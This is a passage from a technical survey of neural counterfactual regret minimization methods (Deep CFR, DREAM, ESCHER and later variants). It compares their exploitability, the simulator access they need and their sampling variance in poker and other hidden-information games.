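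Deep CFR has also done worse than policy gradient methods, though in a very different kind of game. In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested nine solvers on auctions in which two bidders compete for a company. Each bidder gets a noisy estimate of the company's value and makes one sealed bid. On the main auction, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 0.122 and NFSP 0.496, while the policy gradient methods PPO and PPG reached 0.016 and 0.013.

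This comparison favoured the policy gradient methods in two ways. Naboulsi tuned their learning rate, but ran Deep CFR with recommended settings cut down to fit a short run on an ordinary processor. For PPO and PPG, a table also stored the exact average of the network's action probabilities over the second half of training, while Deep CFR's average strategy came from its policy network, which adds fitting error. The auction results are weak evidence about long games such as poker, because each bidder acts only once. Tabular CFR beat all the neural methods, reaching 0.0037 in 69 seconds, compared with about 300 seconds for PPO and PPG.

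Results on the toy poker games conflict. In *BluffJAX*, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) re-implemented Deep CFR for GPUs and found that it almost converged in Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but struggled in Leduc. They suggest that approximation errors may matter more in a game as short as Leduc. They also report the exploitability of a player who acts at random, which is useful for checking other published results.

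In *IFlowNets*, Artman, Di and Perkins (2026) compared Deep CFR with their own method, which trains a network to favour lines of play in proportion to their expected payoff. They ran every method for 10,000 iterations.

| Method | Exploitability in Kuhn poker | Exploitability in Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| IFlowNet | 0.087 | 1.287 |
| Tabular outcome sampling | 0.068 | 2.725 |
| NFSP | 0.417 | 2.691 |
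| Deep CFR | 0.451 | 1.431 |
| Random play, from Reddi and colleagues | 0.458 | 2.374 |

In the IFlowNet comparison, Deep CFR was barely better than random play in Kuhn poker, probably because it was poorly configured. It had almost solved the same game in Reddi and colleagues' test, and Walton and Lisy's tuned Deep CFR runs had slightly beaten the published results. In Leduc, two of the baselines did worse than random play, so the IFlowNet's lead there is over weak opponents.

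Artman and colleagues also report that, in Kuhn poker, Deep CFR ran 0.008 iterations per second and outcome sampling ran 1,211. These speeds are not comparable, because a Deep CFR iteration includes many passes and a full round of training. At its reported speed, Deep CFR would take about two weeks to run 10,000 iterations.

Two of the re-tests used large poker games. In flop hold'em, Xu and colleagues ran a version of Deep CFR that uses outcome sampling, learning only from played episodes. It lost an average of 7.8 chips per game to five rule-based opponents, while their own method won 11.6. This result is weak evidence of how the external-sampling version that Brown and colleagues tested would perform. In eight smaller games, Xu and colleagues found that neural versions of CFR generally converged faster than NFSP, which agrees with the earlier comparisons. Two older policy gradient methods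 did well in Kuhn poker but poorly in the more complex games, so the recent success of policy gradient methods does not extend to all of them.

Milec and colleagues kept external sampling and changed only the learner, replacing the neural networks with gradient-boosted trees. They played this version against Single Deep CFR in 5-flop hold'em, which has about 8 billion infosets per player. They trained several copies of each and played 25 matches of two million hands at every checkpoint. The tree version won by about 100 mbb/g, more than twice Deep CFR's margin over NFSP in limit hold'em.

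The trees took around 15 times as long to train as the neural networks when both used about the same amount of data per iteration. Milec and colleagues then cut the trees' data to a quarter and adjusted other settings, which reduced the total running time to about 1.5 times that of the neural version. Their program was built for neural networks, so some of the remaining gap may come from the implementation. The neural networks had much less training per iteration than in Brown and colleagues' flop hold'em runs, so undertraining may explain some of the trees' lead.

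## What access to the game the methods need

Almost every run described so far used a game program that can go back to an earlier point in a hand and try a different action there. Such a program is easy to provide for poker because the whole game is a short piece of code. In other settings providing one can be impossible, and then Deep CFR cannot run in its standard form.

### Three levels of access

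Some methods have to *list the whole tree*, which means going through every history with the probability of every chance event and both players' strategies at every decision. Others need a *resettable simulator*, a program that can return to an earlier history with the same hidden cards and try another action. Most of the papers call this a perfect simulator. A learner with *episode-only access* can play games from start to finish and see the results, but it cannot return to an earlier history. Xu and colleagues call this the model-free setting.

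| Method | Access needed for training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CFR and CFR+ with complete passes | Whole tree | They compute exact values at every infoset |
| Regression CFR | Whole tree | It trains on exact regrets from complete passes |
| Deep CFR and Single Deep CFR | Resettable simulator | They try all the traverser's actions |
| Double Neural CFR, $k$ above 1 | Resettable simulator | It tries $k$ of the traverser's actions |
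| MCCFR with probing | Resettable simulator | It plays an extra episode from each action left out of the sample |
| Outcome sampling | Episodes only | It takes one action at each decision |
| Robust sampling, $k = 1$ | Episodes only | It takes one action at each decision |
| NFSP | Episodes only | It learns from single played games |

Whether a program can list the whole tree, rather than only reset a simulator, depends mostly on the game's size. Code for the rules of a small game can list its tree by working through every deal and action. The same code would not finish in any practical time on limit hold'em, which has over 10¹⁷ histories. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) notes that the trees Libratus and Pluribus faced were too large for even a moderate number of complete passes, so both programs relied on forms of MCCFR.

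More computing power does not help a learner that has access only to episodes of play. A human opponent, for example, cannot forget a hand and play it again.

### Deep CFR never lists the tree

Training Deep CFR does not require a game tree that a program can enumerate. Each pass samples the deal and the opponent's moves, so the program never goes through all the histories and does not need to know how many there are.

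The main flop hold'em run visits less than a thousandth of the game's histories, which number over 10¹². It makes 9 million passes, 10,000 for each player in each of 450 iterations. In *DREAM*, Steinberger, Lerer and Brown found that an external-sampling pass in this game visits about five times as many states as a single episode. An episode has at most 12 betting decisions and two deals, so the average pass visits at most about 70 states and the whole run at most about 630 million.

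The introduction to *ESCHER* makes the opposite mistake by describing Deep CFR as learning the regrets of outcome sampling, which would mean it could learn from played episodes alone. The paper's background section correctly describes Deep CFR as using external sampling.

### Where a pass has to go back

The Kuhn poker pass from the description of Deep CFR shows which operations need a reset. Player 1, the traverser, has the queen and player 2 has the jack.

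| Step in the pass | Can an episode-only learner do it? |
|---|---|
| Deal the cards | Yes |
| Player 1 checks and player 2 samples a bet | Yes |
| Player 1 folds and loses one chip | Yes, and the game is over |
| Go back to player 2's bet, with player 2 still holding the jack | No |
| Player 1 calls and wins two chips | Only in some other game |
| Average the two payoffs to get 0.5 | No, because it has seen only one of them |
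| Go back to the opening decision, with the same cards | No |
| Player 1 bets and player 2 samples a fold | Only in some other game |
| Store exact advantages for this deal and these replies | No |

The pass goes back twice and reaches three endings of the same deal. A pass goes back once for every action after the first that it tries at each of the traverser's infosets. If the traverser makes three decisions with four actions each, external sampling goes back 63 times per pass. Robust sampling goes back 7 times with $k = 2$ and never with $k = 1$. A smaller $k$ means going back less often, but Double Neural CFR needs the same kind of simulator as Deep CFR unless $k = 1$.

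A program can provide a reset by copying the state of the game before trying an action, or by starting the game again with the same random seed and repeating the same moves. Replaying works even if the game has no save function, as long as the learner controls the random numbers and both players' moves.

Without either option, the learner would have to wait for the same situation to come up again by chance. In flop hold'em, the same four private cards and three public cards come up about once in 28 billion deals. Even the cards the traverser can see, two private and three public, repeat only about once in 26 million deals, and the betting would have to match as well.

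Comparing actions is also less noisy when the program returns to the same hidden cards. Suppose the traverser is equally likely to be ahead or behind, calling wins or loses 2 chips, and raising wins or loses 4. With the same hidden cards for both actions, raising does 2 chips better or worse than calling, so the difference has a variance of 4. If the program drew new hidden cards for each action, the variance would be 4 + 16 = 20.

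Drawing new cards would also be difficult, because they have to be drawn in the proportions that the opponent's play implies. After the bet in the earlier queen example, player 2 holds the king twice as often as the jack, so dealing the two with equal probability would give the wrong advantage. A reset avoids this problem because the history was already reached with the right probability.

### What evaluation and the written loss need

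Evaluating a strategy can take more access to the game than training it. To compute exact exploitability, a program has to find the opponent's best action at every infoset. That action depends on every history in the infoset and everything that can follow, so the calculation covers the whole tree.

Researchers can train on a game without being able to compute the exploitability of the resulting strategy. Li and colleagues could compute exploitability for their four-action version of no-limit hold'em, which has about 3 × 10¹¹ states, but not for the game of about 10¹⁴ states on which they trained their blueprint.

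Steinberger, Lerer and Brown replaced the exact calculation with an estimate that needs only episodes. They froze one player's strategy, which turns the game into an ordinary learning problem for the other player, and trained a standard reinforcement learning program to win as much as possible against that strategy. After 50,000 training iterations, they measured the program's winnings over a million hands to within about 5 mbb/g. Each measurement took 12 hours on six processors.

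This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a perfect opponent might win more. Several training runs reached similar winnings, so the measurement has little random error, but the runs could all have missed the same weakness. The flop hold'em figures in *DREAM* are therefore not comparable with the 37 mbb/g that Brown and colleagues reported for Deep CFR.

Training on the full loss in the conference version of Double Neural CFR would also require a list of all the infosets, or a way of drawing from them at random. This is a weaker requirement than having the whole game tree, since the list needs no payoffs or probabilities. In poker, anyone can generate valid infosets from the rules by combining a hand with a legal betting sequence, but a learner that does not know a game's rules cannot do this. Li and colleagues' program avoids the requirement by training only on visited infosets.

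### Settings without resets

Brown and colleagues name negotiations, auctions and cybersecurity as applications of games with hidden information. In all three, a learner may face live opponents, who will not return to an earlier point as if nothing had happened. Physical systems have the same limitation, because a robot that has knocked something over cannot put every object back exactly as it was. Closed software, such as an online game server that deals its own cards, may not let the learner save a position or fix the random numbers.

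Complete passes are also harder to use against live opponents. Lanctot and colleagues point out that plain CFR needs to know the opponent's strategy, whereas outcome sampling does not.

However, a program that learns from live real-money games can lose a lot of money during training. The regret bound in *DREAM* covers the strategies the algorithm computes, not the actions it takes while learning. With an exploration rate of 0.5, the learner picks a random action at half of its own decisions, and Steinberger, Lerer and Brown note that its regret during training can be arbitrarily high.

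The episode-only experiments in these papers are easier than live play because the program controls both players and records what each of them saw, whereas a human opponent who folds does not show any cards. The researchers ran them on games that have resettable simulators, so they could compare the same game with and without resets. The results show what the methods lose without resets, but the methods have not been tested on a physical system or against live opponents.

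Some games have too many actions for Deep CFR's passes, even when resets are available. If a player can choose among 1,000 bet sizes at each of three decisions, an external-sampling pass has to follow a billion sequences of actions. Brown and colleagues suggest outcome sampling for games with very many actions, so switching to it matters for more than closed software and live opponents.

### Weighting the records

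Brown and colleagues allow other sampling schemes in Deep CFR if the program weights the records properly. Outcome sampling needs weights because the program visits an infoset more often on iterations when the traverser's sampling strategy $\xi$ makes reaching it more likely.

The correction is to multiply each record's loss by $1/\pi_p^{\xi^t}(I)$, one divided by the probability that the traverser's own sampled actions lead to the infoset. With $K$ episodes, iteration $t$ adds about $K\,\pi_p^{\xi^t}(I)\,\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)$ records, and their average is the advantage, $r^t(I,a)/\pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)$. After weighting, the traverser's sampling probability cancels, and the average over all iterations is

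$$\frac{\sum_t K\, r^t(I,a)}{\sum_t K\, \pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)} = \frac{R^T(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_{-p}^{\sigma^t}(I)}.$$

This is the same quantity that Deep CFR's network learns under external sampling.

Suppose an infoset has an external reach of 0.5 on each of two iterations of 10,000 episodes, and the traverser's sampled actions lead there with probability 0.8 on the first iteration and 0.2 on the second.

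| | One iteration | Another iteration | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records stored | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Advantage of raising | 1 | −2 | 0.4 (plain average) |
| Weight on each record | 1.25 | 5 | |
| Total weight | 5,000 | 5,000 | −0.5 (weighted average) |
| Regret of raising | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 (sum) |

Without the weights, the network would learn that raising is good, when its cumulative regret is negative.

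A program can also put the factor into the target and leave the loss unweighted. The mean of the records for an infoset is then $R^T(I,a)/\sum_t \pi^{\xi^t}(I)$, as Xu and colleagues note. This gives the same strategy, but the targets vary much more in size.

Outcome sampling also affects how Deep CFR learns the average strategy. Deep CFR stores strategies at the opponent's infosets, and the traverser's choices affect how often an episode reaches them. The policy network's loss therefore needs a weight of one divided by the traverser's sampling probability. Xu and colleagues omit this weight to avoid the noise it adds, and accept a differently weighted average. Steinberger's method of drawing one stored network per game does not need the weight, because it does not use stored strategies.

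These weights make outcome sampling correct on average, but they also increase its variance, because a few records with large weights can dominate a training batch.

### The bound without resets

Steinberger, Lerer and Brown prove a bound for outcome sampling with exploration rate $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$\frac{R_p^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt T}\left(|\mathcal{I}_p|\sqrt{|A|} + 2\left(\frac{|A|}{\epsilon}\right)^{d}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\rho}}\right),$$

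where $d$ is the largest number of decisions that player $p$ can face in one game. The bound assumes exact regrets, with no error from a network.

The factor $(|A|/\epsilon)^d$ is an upper limit on the importance weight, which is one divided by the probability that the traverser samples a given sequence of $d$ actions. Exploration gives each action a probability of at least $\epsilon/|A|$, so the sequence has a probability of at least $(\epsilon/|A|)^d$. With 3 actions, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 4 decisions, the limit is 6⁴ = 1,296.

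The rest of the proof treats sampling as a series of random errors. On each iteration, the sampled payoffs differ from the true ones by an amount that averages zero but can be as large as the weights allow. The total error grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, by an inequality from *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, so the average error still goes to zero.

Leduc poker has at most 3 actions per decision and 4 decisions per player. Some decisions offer only two actions, so the largest weight that can occur at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is 576, and only at a player's last decision. At the first decision, the weight is at most 6 × 2³ = 48, because the strategy's probability for each later action is at most twice its sampling probability.

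The factor grows rapidly with the length of the game. The figures below assume three actions at each decision. For the two hold'em games, they also assume the maximum of six betting actions per round given by Brown and colleagues, or three per player. An exploration rate of 1 is robust sampling with $k = 1$.

| Game | Decisions per player, at most | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ | $\epsilon = 1$ |
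|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 4 | 810,000 | 1,296 | 81 |
| Flop hold'em | 6 | 729 million | 46,656 | 729 |
| Limit Texas hold'em | 12 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 billion | 531,441 |

Uniform sampling has the smallest worst case, but it spends most of its episodes on moves a good player would never make. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (El Jaafari, 2025) derives the same kind of limit for a program that explores at every infoset, and concludes that deeper games need a carefully chosen $\epsilon$. The exponent in that version counts both players' decisions. With eight decisions in total, the lowest sampling probability would be 1 in 1.7 million, which is a good reason to let only the traverser explore.

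For Leduc, with 144 infosets per player and 95% confidence, the first term in the bracket (the plain CFR term) is 249 and the second is about 6,300. Their sum is 26 times the first term, so the same guarantee takes about 700 times as many iterations as plain CFR. With external sampling, every payoff has a weight of 1, and by the same argument the second term would be only about 5.

The published bound is probably too optimistic, because its proof takes the first term from plain CFR. Outcome sampling runs regret matching on sampled regrets, which can be up to 1,296 times as large as the payoff range, and the guarantee for regret matching weakens in proportion to the range of the regrets. The first term therefore needs the same factor, as in the bound that Lanctot and colleagues proved for outcome sampling. In Leduc, this raises the multiple from 26 to about 1,300, and the number of iterations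 to about 1.7 million times that of plain CFR. An episode takes far less computation than a complete pass, so the difference in total computation is smaller.

### Outcome-sampled Single Deep CFR in poker

Worst-case bounds for CFR are usually far too pessimistic, so the effect on real runs has to be measured in experiments. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown replaced external sampling with outcome sampling in Single Deep CFR, using exploration and the weights described above. They compared the methods on Leduc poker and flop hold'em, with three runs of each.

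The number of passes was set so that each method visited about the same number of states per iteration. An external-sampling pass in Leduc visits 2.6 times as many states as an episode.

| Game | Episodes per iteration, outcome sampling | Passes per iteration, external sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 900 | 346 |
| Flop hold'em | 50,000 | 10,000 |

In Leduc, the 346 passes came from dividing an episode count that suited *DREAM*. This did not handicap external sampling, since Single Deep CFR did better with 346 passes than with the 1,500 Steinberger originally used.

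Outcome-sampled Single Deep CFR performed poorly, and a shortage of data cannot explain this, because it had as many states to learn from as the version with resets. The researchers suspected that the cause was the variance of its records. Results from their own method, DREAM, support this explanation. DREAM adds a learned baseline that reduces variance without changing the average, and it matched Single Deep CFR with external sampling in Leduc. It also outperformed the other episode-only methods in both games.

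Noise is probably worse for a network than for a table. A bad estimate in a table affects one infoset, and later visits average it out. A network shares its weights among all infosets, so a few extreme records can change its output everywhere, and the program then plays its next episodes with the resulting strategy. *ESCHER* cites unstable network training as a reason high-variance updates are especially harmful in neural methods.

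Outcome-sampled Deep CFR appears to have the same weakness in flop hold'em, where Xu and colleagues trained it on 10⁸ episodes and it lost 7.8 chips per game to rule-based opponents. They consider five chips per hand a significant difference in skill between professionals. DREAM lost 2.0 ± 3.1 chips per game to the same opponents, which is consistent with breaking even.

Neural CFR can still be useful with outcome sampling in some games. In Xu and colleagues' eight smaller games, the neural CFR methods that generally converged faster than NFSP all learned from played episodes. El Jaafari got some improvement by changing the training procedure, and his best combination of changes lowered exploitability from 0.156 to 0.063 in Kuhn poker and from 0.370 to 0.239 in Leduc. Using all of his changes together gave 0.172 in Kuhn poker, which was worse than his starting point, and 0.338 in Leduc, which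 was only slightly better. Both games are small enough to solve almost exactly with a table, so an exploitability of 0.239 in Leduc is still a weak result.

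## Later methods that learn from played episodes

Outcome sampling lets Deep CFR learn from played episodes, but its importance weights make the training records too noisy for a network to learn from well. Most methods proposed since 2020 add another network that predicts each action's value, and they differ mainly in how they use its predictions.

### DREAM and learned baselines

Plain outcome sampling gives a value of zero to every action that the episode did not take. A *baseline* replaces that zero with a guess. Earlier tabular programs used baselines, often the average of past results at each history. DREAM, by Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, replaces this average with a network, $\hat Q(h,a)$, and is otherwise Single Deep CFR with outcome sampling.

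After each episode, the program works backwards from the final payoff. At a history $h$ in infoset $I$, it estimates the value of action $a$ as

$$\tilde v(h,a) = \begin{cases} \hat Q(h,a) + \dfrac{\tilde v(h') - \hat Q(h,a)}{\xi(I,a)} & \text{if the episode took } a,\\[2mm] \hat Q(h,a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h'$ is the history that followed and $\xi(I,a)$ is the probability of sampling $a$. The value of the history itself is the average over actions, $\tilde v(h) = \sum_a \sigma(I,a)\,\tilde v(h,a)$.

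The paper prints a minus sign before the fraction in DREAM's formula, but the sign should be a plus, as in the paper's formula for the general technique. The episode takes $a$ with probability $\xi$, so the correction adds $\tilde v(h') - \hat Q(h,a)$ on average. Adding this to the baseline $\hat Q(h,a)$ gives the true value, however inaccurate the baseline is. With a minus sign, the average would be $2\hat Q(h,a) - \tilde v(h')$, so an action worth 4 with a baseline of 3 would appear to be worth 2.

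In the three-action example, folding loses 1, calling wins 2 and raising wins 4, and the strategy plays them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the baselines are −1, 1.5 and 3. If the player raises in the sampled episode, the estimated value of raising is 3 + (4 − 3)/0.3 = 6.33, and the other two actions keep their baselines. The strategy's estimated value is then 2.45, so the estimated advantage of raising is 3.88.

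| Action the episode took | Probability | Estimate for folding | Estimate for calling | Estimate for raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.2 | −2.45 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Call | 0.5 | −2.95 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Raise | 0.3 | −3.45 | −0.95 | 3.88 |
| Average | | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Variance | | 0.12 | 0.42 | 1.56 |

Baselines leave the averages unchanged but reduce the variance for raising from 24.3 to about 1.6, so about six episodes now give the precision that took 97 before. A very bad baseline would increase the variance, because the variance depends on how far the baseline is from the true value.

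Even exact baselines leave some noise. In the Kuhn poker example, calling with the queen still gains 1.5 chips over the current strategy in some episodes and loses 0.5 in others, depending on player 2's card. DREAM also has no baselines for chance events, because averaging over the possible deals would require the game's probabilities. If a card dealt after a call changes the value of the hand, that change enters the correction term, and dividing by $\xi$ magnifies it.

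The program trains the baseline network on single steps of play, using a rule known in reinforcement learning as *expected SARSA*. The target for an action is any immediate payoff plus the network's estimates for the actions at the next position, averaged using the current strategy's probabilities. The network continues from its previous weights on each iteration and needs few training steps, so it adds little to the running time. Its input includes both players' private cards, but this does not give either player hidden information during play, because only the advantage network chooses actions, and that network receives only what its own player knows.

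In Leduc, DREAM matched Single Deep CFR with external sampling and needed two orders of magnitude fewer samples than NFSP. In flop hold'em, it reached far lower exploitability than NFSP after several days of training, although these figures are lower bounds measured with a trained opponent. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown took NFSP's settings from its original paper, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap, as in earlier comparisons.

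### ESCHER: using the predictions directly

DREAM's baseline reduces the noise from what happens after an infoset, but the program still has to weight each record by one divided by the probability that the traverser's sampled actions lead to that infoset. This weight can be very large in a long game. In 2022, McAleer, Farina and colleagues introduced ESCHER, which removes both kinds of importance weight.

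In ESCHER, the traverser samples actions from a fixed strategy that never changes during the run. The experiments used uniform random play, as robust sampling does with $k = 1$. Let $w(I)$ be the probability that these sampled actions lead to infoset $I$. An episode reaches a history $h$ in $I$ with probability $w(I)\,\pi_{-p}^\sigma(h)$, so the average of the recorded regrets, counting episodes that miss $I$ as zero, is

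$$\sum_{h \in I} w(I)\, \pi_{-p}^\sigma(h) \left[ q(h,a) - v(h) \right] = w(I)\, r(I,a),$$

where $q(h,a)$ and $v(h)$ are the true values of the action and the history. The factor $w(I)$ is the same for every action and every iteration, so it cancels in regret matching.

For example, suppose the advantage of raising is 1 on one iteration and −2 on the next, and the opponent's and chance's choices lead to the infoset half the time on both. When the traverser's sampling probabilities for reaching the infoset were 0.8 and 0.2, the records needed weights of 1.25 and 5. If the traverser instead reaches the infoset with probability 0.25 on both iterations, 10,000 episodes produce 1,250 records each time. The unweighted average of all these records is −0.5, which is correct.

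ESCHER also drops the correction term. A network learns the value $q(h,a)$ of each action at each full history, and the program stores

$$\hat r(I,a) = q(h,a) - \sum_{a'} \sigma(I,a')\, q(h,a')$$

for every action. The episode determines only which histories the program visits, and its payoff does not enter the regret estimate.

This removes the variance at a given history, but the value network's errors bias the estimates. With predictions of −1, 1.5 and 3 in the three-action example, ESCHER would store advantages of −2.45, 0.05 and 1.55 every time, while the true values are −3, 0 and 2. More episodes would not correct the estimates unless the value network improved. After the first iteration, the player would call 3% of the time, although calling gains nothing over the old strategy.

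McAleer and colleagues describe the method as unbiased, which is true only when the value network is exact. For an inexact network whose estimated advantages are all within $\epsilon$ of the truth, their appendix adds a term $|\mathcal{I}_p|\,\epsilon$ to the total regret. But an error that recurs on every iteration adds up, so this term should be multiplied by the number of iterations $T$. The average regret then levels off at up to $|\mathcal{I}_p|\,\epsilon$, much as it does for Regression CFR and Deep CFR.

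With fixed sampling, a rare infoset still slows convergence, because the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest $w(I)$. In limit hold'em, uniform play may follow a given sequence of actions only once in 531,441 attempts. The records no longer have huge weights, but the program may collect very few of them in the parts of the game that good players reach.

Each iteration needs two sets of episodes. In the first, both players follow their current strategies with a little added randomness, and the program trains the value network on the final payoffs. In the second, the traverser picks actions uniformly at random and the program stores advantages.

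### ESCHER's variance and match results

McAleer and colleagues measured the variance of all the regret estimates in an iteration, averaged over the first five iterations. They also tested two hybrids of ESCHER and DREAM. The games are *phantom tic-tac-toe*, in which players cannot see each other's moves, and *dark hex*, which hides moves in the same way in Hex, a board game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

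| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Dark hex, 4 × 4 | Dark hex, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCHER | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| ESCHER with DREAM's correction term | 41 | 130 | 330 |
| ESCHER with DREAM's reach weights | 14 million | 310 million | 200,000 |
| DREAM | 46 million | 280 million | 530 million |

Most of DREAM's variance comes from the reach weights. The correction term alone also raises the variance by a factor of more than 100, because it divides by another small probability for each sampled action. Both hybrids played worse than ESCHER in the large games.

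A value network can have low variance and still be inaccurate. One that returned zero for everything would have zero variance and learn nothing. DREAM also puts its reach weights in the training loss instead of the targets, so its network has less scattered numbers to fit, but a few heavily weighted records can still dominate a training batch.

When the methods used tables and exact values in small games, ESCHER's variance was again far lower than that of DREAM and plain outcome sampling. In Leduc, it was 5.3, against 280 for DREAM and 2,200 for outcome sampling. All three still reached similar exploitability. McAleer and colleagues conjecture that variance matters mainly because it destabilises neural networks.

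ESCHER did better against DREAM and NFSP as the games got larger. It was about level with them in phantom tic-tac-toe, beat both in 5 × 5 dark hex, and won over 90% of its matches against them in dark chess, where each player sees only part of the board.

ESCHER's wins over DREAM and NFSP in dark chess are weak evidence of its strength, because both opponents played no better than a random player. Every network saw only the current view of the board and had no memory of earlier turns, so the players lacked the perfect recall that CFR's guarantee assumes. McAleer and colleagues say that none of the methods could be expected to learn a strong strategy this way. They also cut DREAM's training from 4,000 to 500 batches per iteration to keep it within the computer's memory.

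### ARMAC and learning without cumulative regrets

Gruslys and colleagues introduced ARMAC, the advantage regret-matching actor-critic, in the same year as DREAM. It stores past strategies rather than past regrets. To train the regret network, it replays those strategies and recomputes their regrets, according to *Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (Liu, Li and Togelius, 2020). Like DREAM, it trains an action-value network to reduce variance.

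Liu and colleagues went further and avoided cumulative regrets altogether. Their method, Neural ReCFR-B, needs only the opponent's average strategy, from which it learns a *substitute value* $u(I,a)$ for each action. The substitute value $u(I)$ of the infoset is the number that satisfies

$$\sum_a \max\left(u(I,a) - u(I),\, 0\right)^2 = \beta.$$

Regret matching on the differences $u(I,a) - u(I)$ then gives the next strategy. The parameter $\beta$, which shrinks over the run, controls how strongly the player favours the best action.

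Suppose the three actions have substitute values of −1, 2 and 4. If $\beta = 10$, the infoset's value is 1, because (4 − 1)² + (2 − 1)² = 10, and the player raises with probability 3/4 and calls with probability 1/4. If $\beta$ has fallen to 1, the infoset's value is 3 and the player always raises. With $\beta = 0$ everywhere, the method becomes *fictitious play*, in which each player plays a best response to the opponent's average strategy. With another choice of $\beta$, the method is exactly CFR.

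The network can learn these values from the current iteration's episodes. The target for an action is the payoff if the game ends and otherwise the substitute value of the player's next infoset, as in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Training on current episodes avoids the large store of old regrets and the growing error of Double Neural CFR, whose bootstrapped totals carry every past error forward. Liu and colleagues proved that the exact version converges at the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate, and reported that the neural version was competitive with other neural CFR methods while using far fewer resources to train.

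They consider the method model-free if $\beta$ is chosen without private facts about the game. Their recommended formula uses the range of payoffs and the external reach, which includes the chance probabilities, so strictly speaking the formula needs slightly more than played episodes.

### Hierarchical Deep CFR for longer games

In *Hierarchical Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make long games easier by splitting each decision in two. A high-level strategy picks a *skill*, and the skill's own low-level strategy picks the action. Both levels use regret matching, and a DREAM-style baseline reduces the variance at both. A program can also reuse skills from one game in a similar one.

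The bound on average regret is looser than CFR's, so any advantage has to come from how well the networks learn. The bound replaces CFR's factor $\sqrt{|A|}$ with $\sqrt{|Z|} + |Z|\sqrt{|A|}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of skills. With three skills and three actions, that is four times as large.

Chen and colleagues lengthened Leduc and flop hold'em by allowing more raises, and they also added more cards. The table shows the hierarchical method's average winnings, apparently in mbb/g, against other methods that learn from episodes.

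| Game | Decision horizon | Against DREAM | Against outcome-sampled Single Deep CFR | Against ESCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | 4 | −12 ± 54 | +4 ± 64 | −97 ± 92 |
| Longest Leduc | 40 | +197 ± 77 | +587 ± 69 | +177 ± 118 |
| Flop hold'em | 8 | +185 ± 37 | +68 ± 37 | +72 ± 322 |
| Longer flop hold'em | 20 | +282 ± 14 | +343 ± 15 | −261 ± 522 |

In ordinary Leduc, the hierarchical method and DREAM performed about equally well. DREAM struggled to converge in the longer versions, and its exploitability sometimes fell and then rose. This pattern fits the claim that baselines do not remove enough noise in long games. The margins of error against ESCHER in flop hold'em are too wide to show which method is better.

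### Discounted CFR with bootstrapping

DREAM and ESCHER are both based on older versions of CFR. Tabular solvers have since become much faster by discounting old regrets, resetting negative ones to zero, and predicting the next regrets. In 2025, Xu and colleagues added these improvements to neural CFR in two methods, VR-DeepDCFR+ and VR-DeepPDCFR+, where VR stands for variance reduction.

A reservoir of old records cannot reproduce a reset, so the methods bootstrap. On iteration $t$, the cumulative network learns the target

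$$\max\left(R(I,a \mid \theta^{t-1}),\, 0\right) \cdot \frac{(t-1)^\alpha}{(t-1)^\alpha + 1} + \bar r(I,a),$$

where $\bar r(I,a)$ is the new advantage, estimated with a baseline. The fraction discounts the old total. With $\alpha = 2$, it is 0.5 on the second iteration, 0.8 on the third and over 0.99 from the eleventh onwards. If no resets intervene, the first iteration's advantages end up with about 27% of their original weight.

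Suppose the old outputs on the third iteration are 6, 2 and −4, and the new advantages are −1, 3 and −2. The targets are 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8, 0.8 × 2 + 3 = 4.6, and 0 − 2 = −2, where 0 replaces the negative old output. Regret matching then plays the first action 45% of the time and the second 55%, while plain CFR would play each of them half the time.

Xu and colleagues apply the reset to the old output before adding the new regret, whereas the tabular algorithm applies it afterwards. Resetting a sum that contains a single noisy sample would push the total up on average, which is the problem Burch found when he combined sampling with CFR+.

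VR-DeepPDCFR+ also trains a separate network on the latest advantages and uses its output as a prediction of the next ones. The player acts as if the predicted advantages had already been added to the totals. In the example, the discount for the next step is 0.9, so the predicted totals are 2.42, 7.14 and −2, and the player chooses the second action 75% of the time.

The baseline works as in DREAM. Xu and colleagues rejected ESCHER's approach because it needs accurate values and therefore long training. Their method sums advantages instead of regrets, so each iteration's weight changes with the opponent's play. CFR's standard proof therefore does not cover these sums, and Xu and colleagues do not prove convergence.

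The experiments compared seven methods on eight games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, and two sizes each of Liar's Dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. The largest has about 81,000 infosets. With 10 million episodes per run and four runs each, the two new methods converged faster than DREAM and outcome-sampled Deep CFR in most games. In tests on four games, VR-DeepPDCFR+ converged more slowly without its baseline, and more slowly still when its update was replaced with that of Linear CFR or plain CFR.

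After 100 million training episodes in flop hold'em, VR-DeepDCFR+ won an average of 11.6 ± 1.2 chips per hand and VR-DeepPDCFR+ won 11.3 ± 0.9 against five rule-based players whose styles ranged from cautious to aggressive. DREAM roughly broke even. The big blind was 100 chips, so 11.6 chips is 116 mbb/g. This is a good result against weak, fixed opponents, but a strategy that beats them soundly can still be easy for a strong opponent to exploit. Xu and colleagues did not estimate exploitability in this game.

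The comparison also favoured the new methods because Xu and colleagues searched 25 combinations of the discounting parameters and kept the ones with the lowest final exploitability, while the older methods mostly ran with published settings. Xu and colleagues did not test ESCHER.

### What the methods still need

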